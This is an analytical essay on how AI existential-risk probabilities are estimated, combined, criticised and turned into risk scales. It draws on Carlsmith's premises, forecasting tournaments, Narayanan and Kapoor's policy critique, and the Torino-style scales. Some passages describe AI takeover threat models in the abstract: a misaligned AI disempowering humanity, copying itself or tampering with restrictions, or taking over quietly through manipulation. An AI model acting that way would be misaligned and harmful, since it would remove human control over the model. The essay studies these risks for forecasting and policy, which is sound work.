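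The practical evidence slightly favours averaging odds. On 847 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, averaging odds gave a Brier score (a measure of error, where lower is better) of 0.116, and averaging probabilities gave 0.122. But those forecasts all lay between 1% and 99%, so they don't show how to combine 0.00002% with 77%. When estimates differ that much, the modeller may do better not to combine them into a single number. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of methods for combining probabilities, also covers imprecise probabilities, which represent a group's view as a set of probabilities instead of one.

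Froolow's critics could accept either method for combining *experts*. One suggested averaging odds to combine people's estimates of each input, simulating the model with distributions around those averages, and then taking the arithmetic mean of the results. Froolow's survey analysis did not separate combining people's opinions from averaging over possible worlds, because it treated each mixture of opinions as a world we might live in. The order of the steps also affects the result. Averaging the odds for each question before multiplying gives the 18.7% in the survey table, while multiplying first and then averaging the odds gives 1.6%.

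### The Analytica model

In 2023 the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model in the program Analytica. Users set a slider for each of the six premises and can compare their result with those of Carlsmith and his reviewers. They can also replace the single numbers with distributions and weight some reviewers more than others.

The model converts each probability to the logarithm of its odds and fits a bell curve to the reviewers' answers on that scale. It then draws values from the curve and converts them back into probabilities, which keeps every draw between 0 and 100%. For example, if the middle estimate is 40% and the curve has a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of the draws fall between 20% and 64%. With these distributions, the median risk was about 1%, but there was a 10% chance that it exceeded 15%.

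The team started from Carlsmith's 5% and steadily increased the uncertainty about all six inputs. The median fell to about 0.75%, but the mean fell only slightly, and only because the model holds each input's median fixed but not its mean. The team concluded that the fall in risk was an illusion. Their model, like Froolow's, treats the six inputs as independent, so it probably understates the mean if the same doubts affect several premises.

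Users can also allow for the possibility that detailed arguments like Carlsmith's are unreliable. The model asks how much risk they would infer from broader considerations, which include:

- what happened to other species when humans arrived
- how often past predictions of human extinction were wrong
- how unlikely it is that this century is the most important in history
- how accurate long-range forecasts have been, especially about new technologies

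Users then choose how to weight these considerations against the six premises. Suppose the estimate is 10% from the premises and 2% from the broader considerations. If the premises get three times the weight, the weighted average of the probabilities is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would lower this to 6%.

Giving outside evidence an explicit weight is better than quietly lowering the final answer by a few points, because others can see the weight and dispute it. But nobody has a good way of choosing the weight. Using one also risks counting the same consideration twice. Someone who set the disempowerment slider low because past predictions of doom failed would lower her estimate again for the same reason when she applied the weight.

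Weighting doesn't correct faults in the chain itself. Workshop participants noticed that the step requiring a trillion dollars of damage doesn't fit a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure. No distribution for that step's probability would fix this, because the uncertainty is structural, which means it is about which steps the model should have. Froolow tried merging some of the six steps, leaving four. This made very low risks somewhat less common but hardly changed the geometric mean. Both models are still chains. The Analytica team suggested comparing theirs with a model in which survival requires several successes.

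### What to report

A forecaster using the three-condition model from the start of the section should publish the mean, 14%, and the distribution around it. The median is 8%, with 30% of combinations below 3% and 22% above 25%. She should also say which inputs matter most, which she can find by setting each input in turn to its low value and then its high value, and recalculating the mean each time.

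| Condition | Mean risk at its low value | Mean risk at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Companies build very capable AI | 12% | 16% |
| The AI is misaligned | 6% | 22% |
| People fail to stop it | 2% | 32% |

Research on whether people could stop a misaligned system would clearly narrow her estimate more than research on whether companies will build one. She should also report how the result changes if inputs are correlated. If the last two inputs are always both low, both middle or both high, the mean rises from 14% to 20%.

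Finally, she should report the result from a model with a different structure. Suppose a model based on layers of safety gives 30%, she can't resolve the difference between that and the chain's 14%, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that the chain is the better description. Her overall estimate is then 0.7 × 14% + 0.3 × 30% = 18.8%. She should publish the 14%, the 30% and the 70% with it, so that a reader who trusts the layers more can recalculate the total.

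## Whether the numbers are reliable enough to guide decisions

A forecaster can follow every rule of probability and report her uncertainty honestly while using inputs that are little better than guesses. Whether anyone should act on her result depends partly on who is acting and how much the action would burden other people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments, at least, should not act on such estimates.

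### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from political legitimacy that a government that restricts people because of a probability has to be able to explain that probability to them. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One of their examples is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would immediately burden the people and companies that benefit from such models because of a speculative future danger. The forecaster therefore has to give the government a justification that could convince a sceptic, and Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three possible sources for one.

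A forecaster might base an estimate on past cases. Insurers do this for car accidents, and choosing a different set of drivers might change their estimate by 20%, which is accurate enough for insurance. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases helps us predict whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. Freitas-Groff's starting probabilities range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which somewhat supports their argument.

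Risk estimates can also rest on theory, as they do for asteroids. Scientists use observations of thousands of small impacts to infer how often large ones occur, and data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The nearest equivalent for AI relies on the much shakier assumption that general AI would need about as much computation as a human brain, and it doesn't address whether people would keep control.

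The only remaining basis for the estimates is personal judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to distinguish on the published graph. The estimates of these two quarters differed by a factor of at least 100, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might produce, such as the idea that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

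Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good record on other questions is little reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of rare events. Suppose the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Forecaster F always gives the true probability. Forecaster G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. G therefore overestimates the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000. But the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and by very little, so luck affects their scores much more than this difference does. If ε is G's minimum, F's average advantage per question is roughly ε² under a logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting that advantage takes about 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶ questions, which is a hundred million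 or a trillion when ε is 1%.

Their conclusion that nobody could ever detect such overestimates is too strong. They need so many questions partly because F and G answer different ones. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 would be enough, or about a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. There is also a simpler check. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and her figures are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The more serious obstacle, which they raise first, is that skill at forecasting 300 other rare events might not extend to human extinction.

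Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about extinction. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so a forecaster with a wide range of estimates does better to report the mean of the range than the median. Froolow's critics pointed out that the mean is the right figure for a decision, so this last point isn't evidence of bias. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people.

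Their conclusion is narrower than their title may suggest. They accept that one can in principle assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to forecasts of AI risk as academic work or as help for private companies. They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing. They still want governments to act on the risk, since some policies would be worthwhile whether it is large or negligible.

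### Testing the replies

One reader who commented on the essay agreed that the forecasts are unreliable but asked whether the same uncertainty applies to both sides of the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk. That is also a forecast about existential risk, and by their own standard they need to justify it to a sceptic, which they promise to do in a later essay. The reader added that if policies should be helpful even when the risk is negligible, they should also be helpful when it is high.

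Both points seem right, but they don't justify restrictions. Under the argument from legitimacy, people remain free to build what they like if nobody knows how large the risk is. A stronger objection to that argument is that it treats restrictions as imposed on people but not the risk, although companies that build dangerous systems would impose that risk on everyone else. A reasonable person can also reject the belief that the risk is negligible.

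Another reply is that a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has a policy. Let C be the cost of a rule, r the fraction of the risk it removes and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. The rule is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above C / (r × L). Suppose a rule would cost a country $20 billion and remove a tenth of the risk. If the country values the lives of its 300 million people at $10 million each, the loss is $3,000 trillion and the threshold is about 0.007%. A government that rejects the rule is acting as if the risk were lower than that, or as if the rule wouldn't work.

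The second possibility greatly weakens this reply. If the rule is as likely to raise the risk by a tenth as to lower it by a tenth, its expected benefit is zero whatever the probability of catastrophe. Another commenter on the essay pointed out a related difficulty. A climate scientist can calculate what happens if nobody cuts emissions, but making an AI system do what its owner wants is part of selling a good product, so it is hard to say what "no safety work" would mean or how much a rule would add to it. A government needs an estimate of what its rule would change, which p(doom) doesn't provide.

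The very low threshold is also a problem because, with stakes this large, almost any rule meets it, including rules that contradict each other. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell outweighs anything a believer gives up on earth.

The strongest of these replies is that numbers make disagreement easier to inspect. When two officials both call the risk "serious", one may mean 0.1% and the other 20%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people whose estimates were about that far apart could look for the future events that would change their minds most. Narayanan and Kapoor think numbers only add confusion. They cite Lina Khan, who as head of the US Federal Trade Commission considered herself an optimist because her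 p(doom) was only 15%, while they would reserve "optimist" for people with figures about a thousand times lower. But this example supports giving numbers, because if Khan had just said she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed that she meant something so different from what they would mean.

Readers still can't tell from a single figure why two people disagree. For that, both people have to publish the separate parts of their estimates, as people who build composite models do, and the two sides agree on this more than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the tournament for publishing the forecasters' reasoning, and say policymakers should ignore surveys that report only an average. A model like Carlsmith's, with a written defence of every premise, is closer to what they ask for than any headline figure. It still falls short, because a sceptic can follow his reasons for giving disempowerment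 40% and find nothing that rules out 4%.

### Whether anyone can test the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts might improve with better evidence or theory. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) raise the possibility that we can't get either. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They call it "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

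It would be unsafe to test the hypothesis that AI would cause human extinction by experiment without already being confident that it is false. Even indirect experiments usually require building more powerful AI, which would add to the risk if there is one. That leaves theoretical models, and a simplified one can be good enough. Kovarik and colleagues consider the argument that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon will have moved. A crude model can test that argument only if it includes the Moon's motion.

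The argument they want to test says that people can't specify their values perfectly, that an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have reasons to take the world apart for resources, that people couldn't survive this, and that a powerful enough AI would get around any restrictions. They derive five conditions that a model must meet to be informative about it:

- Its designers must have tried to make it reasonably accurate, or chosen it for its accuracy.
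- The things people care about can't be basic units of the model. If the AI just has one button marked "help" and another marked "harm", the difficulty of specifying values has disappeared.
- The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything in the model's world.
- Some outcome must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have at least one way around restrictions. Perhaps it can influence other agents that respond flexibly, copy itself, tamper with restrictions that are themselves part of the model's world, or exploit something its designers didn't know about.

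To prove anything with such a model, experts must also be able to find the AI's best strategy and show that it is the best. They can do this for some forms of poker and for simple decision problems, but not for the real world, which meets all five conditions. Each condition makes a model harder to solve, so one that meets all five may be too complex for proofs. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that the danger could be "invisible to current scientific methods", whether or not it is real.

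They offer this as a possibility and haven't ruled out a solvable model that meets the five conditions. Their hypothesis concerns unlimited optimization, which may never be achievable, so even proving it wouldn't give a probability of extinction by 2100. They also allow that researchers might split the question into smaller ones and study each with a manageable model. Composite models are built on the same hope, although this approach works better for studying whether AI systems seek power than whether humanity would recover.

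There may be no theory that can settle forecasters' disagreements about the risk of human extinction from AI. If so, a government that waits for proof before acting would wait just as long whether or not the danger is real, so the lack of proof is not evidence of safety.

Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reports, and he includes himself when he says 10–20%. Yann LeCun also calls any such figure a wild guess, yet he is confident that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Both men distrust the numbers but still think they know something about the size of the risk. A gut feeling can be informative if the person has often found out whether similar feelings were right, as an experienced nurse has with patients who are about to get worse. Hinton has had decades of such feedback about neural networks but none about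 the end of civilization, so his guess deserves more weight on the early premises of a model than on the late ones.

### How forecasters have done on AI questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 resolved questions out of the 172 in the 2022 tournament. The forecasters did badly on the AI questions. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. The first three rows are for standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the last is for AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

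| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. But language models improved faster than expected, which affected all four, so the results count as something closer to one large surprise. Both groups expected much faster progress than occurred in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so neither was simply too cautious about technology.

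Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who does use the extinction estimates to prefer the superforecasters', because past research found that trained forecasters outperform experts. The results on the resolved questions don't support that advice, and the results on AI are evidence against it.

More recent comparisons of forecasts with outcomes mostly show that people underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with eighteen months of progress and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts underestimated it somewhat. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in 2025 that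 general AI might well arrive by 2030, but he also rates his own forecasts as too slow. A forecaster who published her results on Planned Obsolescence overestimated AI's benchmark performance in 2025 and greatly underestimated its revenue.

The superforecasters were surprised by how quickly AI became capable, but that is only one of the early premises, so their surprise doesn't show that they underestimated the risk of extinction too. In their answers on Carlsmith's report, they already gave advanced AI an 80% chance by 2070, and raising that to 100% would increase the product of their medians by only a quarter. Their overall estimates were low mostly because they expected people to cope. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, so it should lower that expectation somewhat, but no question resolved so far directly tests whether people will cope.

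The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about existential risk. Short-range skill might not carry over to forecasts for 2100. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days away. The year 2100 is about ninety times further off than 300 days.

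Even on the short questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two crude rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which favored the no-change rule. That rule would also have been right about human extinction every year so far, but it would be wrong in the year extinction happened.

Composite models also depend on conditional questions, which may require a different skill from ordinary forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional ones when tested about a year ago. A language model's success at predicting elections therefore doesn't show that it can reliably estimate the probability of each premise given the earlier ones.

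More evidence will arrive in 2030, when another group of tournament questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to find out which members of a newer panel are best at forecasting AI benchmarks and what else they believe, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. If the best of them share a view of extinction risk, that would be some reason to adjust one's own estimate towards theirs, though a weak one for the reasons above.

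### How much risk a planner would accept

An unreliable estimate can still be good enough if the decision would be the same anywhere within its range. To find out, one needs to know how much risk is acceptable. Growiec and Prettner calculate this for an imaginary planner who cares about everyone's welfare and must choose between two futures. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With one, it grows by 30% a year, but there is a probability p that the AI is misaligned and everyone dies at once. If W₀ is total welfare in the first future and W₁ is total welfare in the second when things go well, the planner is indifferent when W₀ = (1 − p) × W₁, so the highest acceptable risk is

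p = 1 − W₀ / W₁

Welfare depends on how much people gain from becoming richer, which economists describe with a number θ, the degree of risk aversion. The benefit of consuming an amount C is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

When θ is 1, this becomes the logarithm of C, so every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. When θ is 1.5, it becomes 2 × (1 − 1/√C), which stays below 2. People already close to that ceiling would gain little from fast growth, but they would lose all their future benefits in an extinction. The middle column below gives the results for a planner who discounts future benefits by 3% a year.

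| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable risk of extinction | Same calculation with C = 50 today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk-aversion value of 1.5, which fits most studies of individual behavior, and conclude that the planner should refuse the AI unless it is almost completely safe. They admit that people's attitudes to financial risk may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat extinction, and that a few leaders who are unusually willing to take risks may make the decision.

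The right-hand column tests another assumption. The formula measures consumption as a multiple of the level at which being alive is worth no more than being dead, which Growiec and Prettner suggest interpreting as bare subsistence. Their results imply that they set today's consumption at about 47,000 times that level, which is hard to believe if the level is subsistence. At that multiple, people have already reached 99.5% of the ceiling. At 50 times, they have reached 86%, so growth is worth more to them and the planner accepts about thirty times as much risk. The planner still prefers caution, but the 0.28% figure depends too heavily on this assumption to be written into a regulation.

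Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even with θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Consumption in this future grows by 30% a year, so giving up seven-eighths of it sets people back only about seven years. Growiec and Prettner take such results as evidence that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Perhaps it does, but the planner is paying out of the enormous wealth that follows a successful takeover, so the 87.5% figure can't be used to set a safety budget today.

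The calculation shows that the precision of an estimate may matter little. In Growiec and Prettner's illustration of nine well-known views, the chance of misalignment given a takeover ranged from 1% for LeCun to 100% for Yudkowsky. All nine exceed 0.28%, the limit when θ is 1.5, so a planner with that θ would refuse the gamble whichever view was right. If θ is 1, the limit is 45%, and she would accept the gamble on the five views that put misalignment at 40% or less and refuse it on the four that put it at 50% or more. Years of research that narrowed the risk from "between 1% and 40%" to "about 10%" would change neither decision, but agreeing on θ would.

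The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for a smaller danger, damage to a reactor's core, is one accident per 10,000 years of operation. A reactor at that limit has a 0.28% chance of such an accident in 28 years, which is most of its working life. The planner's tolerance for human extinction is about the same, even though core damage need not kill anybody. Someone who finds the nuclear limit reasonable should probably find 0.28% too high for extinction, unless they expect AI to bring benefits far greater than those of electricity.

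### Uses that survive large errors

Using the numbers to find the premise that matters most is fairly safe. If the superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment should have been 10%, that premise would still be their largest disagreement with Carlsmith and the best place to look for evidence.

A ranking of risks is reliable only when the gaps between the estimates are larger than the errors in them. Growiec and Prettner put humanity's expected lifespan under natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes at a few hundred thousand years or more. If that lifespan is 300,000 years, the chance of extinction from these dangers over 75 years is 0.025%. The superforecasters' median for AI was 0.38%, about fifteen times as high. AI would therefore still rank above natural dangers if they had overestimated its risk tenfold, but not if they had overestimated it a hundredfold, which is the kind of error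 that worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

Comparisons between risks with similar estimates are much less dependable. Suppose a forecaster puts AI takeover at 5% and an AI-designed pandemic at 3%, and each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the chance that takeover is the larger risk is only about 63% (taking a factor of three as one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). If she has overestimated both by the same factor, perhaps because she is generally pessimistic, their order stays the same. She should therefore consider whether her errors are likely to be shared before she moves money from one problem to the other.

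Cost-benefit analysis is even riskier, because the stakes multiply any error in the probability. The $20 billion rule discussed earlier had a threshold of 0.007%. A government that believed the risk was 1% would value the rule at $3 trillion and adopt it, while one that believed the risk was 0.001% would value it at $3 billion and reject it. Governments have no track record or theory that could establish which estimate is right.

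## Turning a probability into a risk level

Many people hear about a risk only as a category, such as a red flag on a beach or a category 4 hurricane, and never see its probability. Anyone designing a risk scale has to choose which quantities it combines, where each level begins, and what people should do at each level. These choices can matter as much as the estimate. For example, a 5% risk of an AI catastrophe is the fourth of six levels on one published scale and the highest level on another.

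### The Torino scale

Most such scales are modeled on the Torino scale, which astronomers use for asteroids. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at MIT, developed it in the 1990s, and a working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999 at a meeting in Turin (Torino in Italian). It combines the probability of a collision with the energy of the impact to give a whole number from 0 to 10. The table condenses NASA's current wording.

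| Level | Colour | Meaning | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | practically no chance of a collision, or an object too small to matter | none |
| 1 | Green | routine discovery, collision extremely unlikely | none from the public |
| 2–4 | Yellow | close pass; at 3 and 4, at least a 1% chance of local or regional destruction | attention from astronomers; at 3 and 4, from the public too if the date is less than ten years away |
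| 5–7 | Orange | serious but uncertain threat, regional at 5 and global at 6 and 7 | more observation, and perhaps contingency planning |
| 8–10 | Red | certain collision with local, regional or global effects | none stated |

*The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000) defines "certain" as a probability above 99%. It also acknowledges that there is no perfect way to turn such a many-sided risk into one number.

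The asteroid 2024 YR4, discovered in December 2024, soon reached level 3 on the scale, when its estimated chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 passed 1%. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025) reported that the estimate peaked at 3.1% and then fell to 0.004%. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* gives a peak of 2.8%. Both peaks correspond to level 3, so the public didn't have to work out which was right.

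The probability rose before it fell because of how astronomers rule out orbits. Suppose an asteroid has 1,000 equally likely orbits and 10 of them hit Earth, a 1% chance. If new observations rule out 700 orbits that miss, the chance rises to 10 in 300, or 3.3%. The next observations may then rule out all 10 that hit. As Binzel put it in Smithsonian Magazine, any number between zero and one "is just the space of your uncertainty". Astronomers usually settle the question within weeks or months, but a forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 3% can't promise an answer that soon.

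An asteroid's level on the Torino scale doesn't depend on the time remaining before a possible impact. Two identical asteroids that each have a 2% chance of hitting Earth get the same level even if one would arrive in five years and the other in eighty. Several of the suggested responses do depend on the date, which partly makes up for this. At level 6, for instance, governments may need to plan if the encounter is less than thirty years away.

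Another asteroid scale, the Palermo scale, does account for the time until a possible impact. It compares the chance of a particular impact with the chance that some other object of the same size will hit Earth first. If such objects hit Earth about once every 1,000 years, a 1% chance of impact ten years from now equals the background risk, and a 1% chance a hundred years from now is about a tenth of it. Nobody could build the same scale for AI, because there is no background rate of AI catastrophes to compare with.

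Astronomers revised the Torino scale's wording, but not the calculations behind its levels, in a book chapter published in late 2004, and publicized the change in 2005. Critics had complained that the scale was frightening people. Level 1 originally covered "events meriting careful monitoring", by which astronomers meant that they should keep track of the object. Rayl (2005), in *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System*, quotes Binzel's explanation that the public took the phrase to mean that scientists were worried. The level 1 label became "routine discovery". For levels 2 to 4, "meriting concern" became "meriting attention by astronomers".

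Binzel had also followed the criticism of the colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US Department of Homeland Security used at the time. People complained that they couldn't tell from the alerts what to do or when to start worrying, so he tried to make both clear in the revised Torino scale. The designers of an AI scale would need to do the same, and they should test the wording on people outside the field before publishing it.

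### A colour scale for global catastrophes

In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (2017, published in *Futures* in 2018), Turchin and Denkenberger adapted this idea to all threats to humanity. Each threat's colour depends mainly on the probability that it will cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The actions come from an earlier classification by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel.

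| Colour | Probability in 100 years | Matching action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | below 0.00001% | do nothing | the Sun becoming a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | minor tax incentives | asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | major programmes, such as a carbon tax | supervolcanic eruption |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | full-scale nuclear war |
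| Red | 10–100% | rationing, population control, strict regulation | uncontrolled AI |
| Purple | imminent | economy organized around preventing extinction | a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis |

Most bands span a factor of 100 because Turchin and Denkenberger think experts can estimate such probabilities to within about a factor of ten at best. The red band spans only a factor of ten, to separate the most serious risks more finely.

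The orange level is wide enough to include three very different estimates from the work on Carlsmith's premises: the 0.2% that comes from multiplying the superforecasters' medians, the 1% they gave directly, and Carlsmith's own 5%. The scale therefore doesn't show the 25-fold disagreement between the lowest and highest estimates. That is reasonable if a government would do the same thing at 0.2% as at 5%, but not if it is deciding how much to spend.

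The three figures also don't quite fit the scale, so a forecaster has to convert them before she can look up a colour. They run to 2070, while the scale covers a century. If the risk were the same every year, Carlsmith's 5% over about fifty years would become just under 10% over a hundred, which is almost red. The scale is also for extinction and assumes that nobody tries to prevent the catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith estimates the risk of disempowerment and allows for people's efforts to prevent it.

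#### Why AI was red

Turchin and Denkenberger rate AI red, although in a second table they put the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1–10%, which is orange. They put synthetic biology in the same probability row and rate it orange. The ratings seem to differ because synthetic biology appears in the column for human extinction, while AI appears in the more severe column for the destruction of all life on Earth. They add that AI could spread through the universe and prevent other civilizations from appearing.

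They also let experts raise or lower a colour for other reasons, such as how preventable a risk is or whether it could set off other catastrophes. A risk that people need to act on within about five years might go up one colour, though they warn that doing this too much would draw attention away from long-term dangers. They include disasters smaller than extinction because they assume that a global catastrophe has at least a 1% chance of leading to extinction, and a collapse of civilization a 10% chance. For example, they put the risk of a 10% shortfall in the world's food at about 1% a year, or 63% over a century. A 1% chance of that leading to extinction gives a risk of 0.6%, which matches the orange they assign it.

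Each of these adjustments is sensible on its own, but there is no fixed rule for how far each should move a colour. Turchin and Denkenberger prefer to let a rule develop through use. Until one does, readers can't tell whether "red" means a 40% chance of extinction or a 5% chance of something worse.

Turchin and Denkenberger also allow experts to choose a colour when the probability is unknown, as they say it is for AI. According to their forum post about the scale, the colour then stands for the level of prevention required. This makes the scale circular, because AI would be rated red on the grounds that it needs drastic regulation, and the red rating would then be used to justify that regulation.

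They argue in defence that the right action often doesn't depend much on the exact probability. They say an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting Earth would call for nearly the same response as one with a 25% chance. That is probably true, but on their own scale 5% is orange and 25% is red, and the matching actions are as different as a large research project and rationing.

#### Whom the scale is for

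One reader of the forum post asked who would use the scale. The reader thought people interested in global risks would find it too simple, and that even curious members of the public might. The reader also thought the scale could draw policymakers' attention to neglected risks, but saw no setting where they would discuss it, since officials in defence and emergency agencies already discuss these matters in more technical terms.

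The reply was that the scale has three audiences: the public, policymakers, and researchers who study different risks and need a common language. It also included a prediction that, although no worldwide body for such communication exists yet, the United Nations would eventually create a committee on global risks, which could use the scale much as other organizations use hurricane categories. The reply is clearer about who might read the scale than about who would act on it. The Torino scale works partly because astronomers assign the levels by an agreed calculation and particular agencies respond to them.

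Another reader objected to the yellow rating for global warming, since some warming in the next century is almost certain. Turchin and Denkenberger replied that a global catastrophe should be more like a single event, because otherwise cancer would qualify. For AI, that rule would exclude gradual disempowerment.

### A Torino scale for AI

The physicist Tommaso Dorigo proposed a scale specifically for AI on the website Science 2.0. He sorts threats by likelihood, with boundaries at 0.01%, 1%, 10% and 50%, and by severity, with three levels. Low-severity threats, which affect a limited area or system, score from 0 to 4. Medium-severity threats, which disrupt society, score from 4 to 8. Existential threats score 10 if their probability is above 0.01% and 9 if it is lower.

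The estimates of 0.2%, 1% and 5% would therefore all score 10. If safety research cut the risk from 5% to 0.2%, the score wouldn't change. A risk of one in a trillion would still score 9, higher than a 40% chance of a major disruption to society, which scores 8. On the original Torino scale, an asteroid can score 10 only if a collision is certain, and an uncertain threat of global catastrophe scores at most 7.

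Dorigo's rule follows from the view that any appreciable chance of extinction deserves the greatest attention. It fits less well with his stated aim of directing attention to the threats with the highest product of likelihood and severity. The scale could hardly rank several existential threats against each other, though his list of seven threats includes only one that is existential by definition, a superintelligence with goals misaligned with humanity's.

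He calls the likelihoods "totally arbitrary" and says that nobody should allocate resources based on the scores. He intends the scores to start an argument about the numbers and about which threats are missing. His likelihood bands are more useful for that than his final score, because they at least separate 0.2% from 5%.

### Spreading the probability over several levels

A scale can spread a risk across several levels. The survey of 272 experts mentioned earlier, by the research group MIT FutureTech, covered 24 AI risks and had the experts divide 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk. These are the thresholds for deaths and money from MIT FutureTech's full table, which also covers eight other kinds of harm, such as damage to infrastructure, democracy and privacy.

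| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | at most minor injuries | under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1–100 million |
| 4 Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

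Suppose ten experts all think a risk has a 60% chance of causing severe harm and a 40% chance of causing catastrophic harm. If they could choose only one level, all ten would choose "severe", and a reader might conclude that they saw no chance of a catastrophe. If they could divide points among the levels instead, they could also report the 40% chance of catastrophic harm.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives these results for the five risks that the experts judged most severe, assuming that organizations and governments take no new measures against AI risks before 2030.

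| Risk | Average level | Chance of catastrophic harm (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) |

The average levels are nearly identical, although the chance of catastrophe is much higher in the first row than in the last. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how to calculate such an average. If a risk has a 20% chance of level 1, 30% each of levels 2 and 3, 15% of level 4 and 5% of level 5, the average is 2.55. But a risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm has the same average as one with equal chances of level 1 and level 5. The relevant figure for extinction risk is therefore the probability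 of the top level rather than the average.

In the survey's other scenario, with pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI fell by eight percentage points to 9%, and the chance from dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. If each risk had been reported only as a single level, that level might not have changed.

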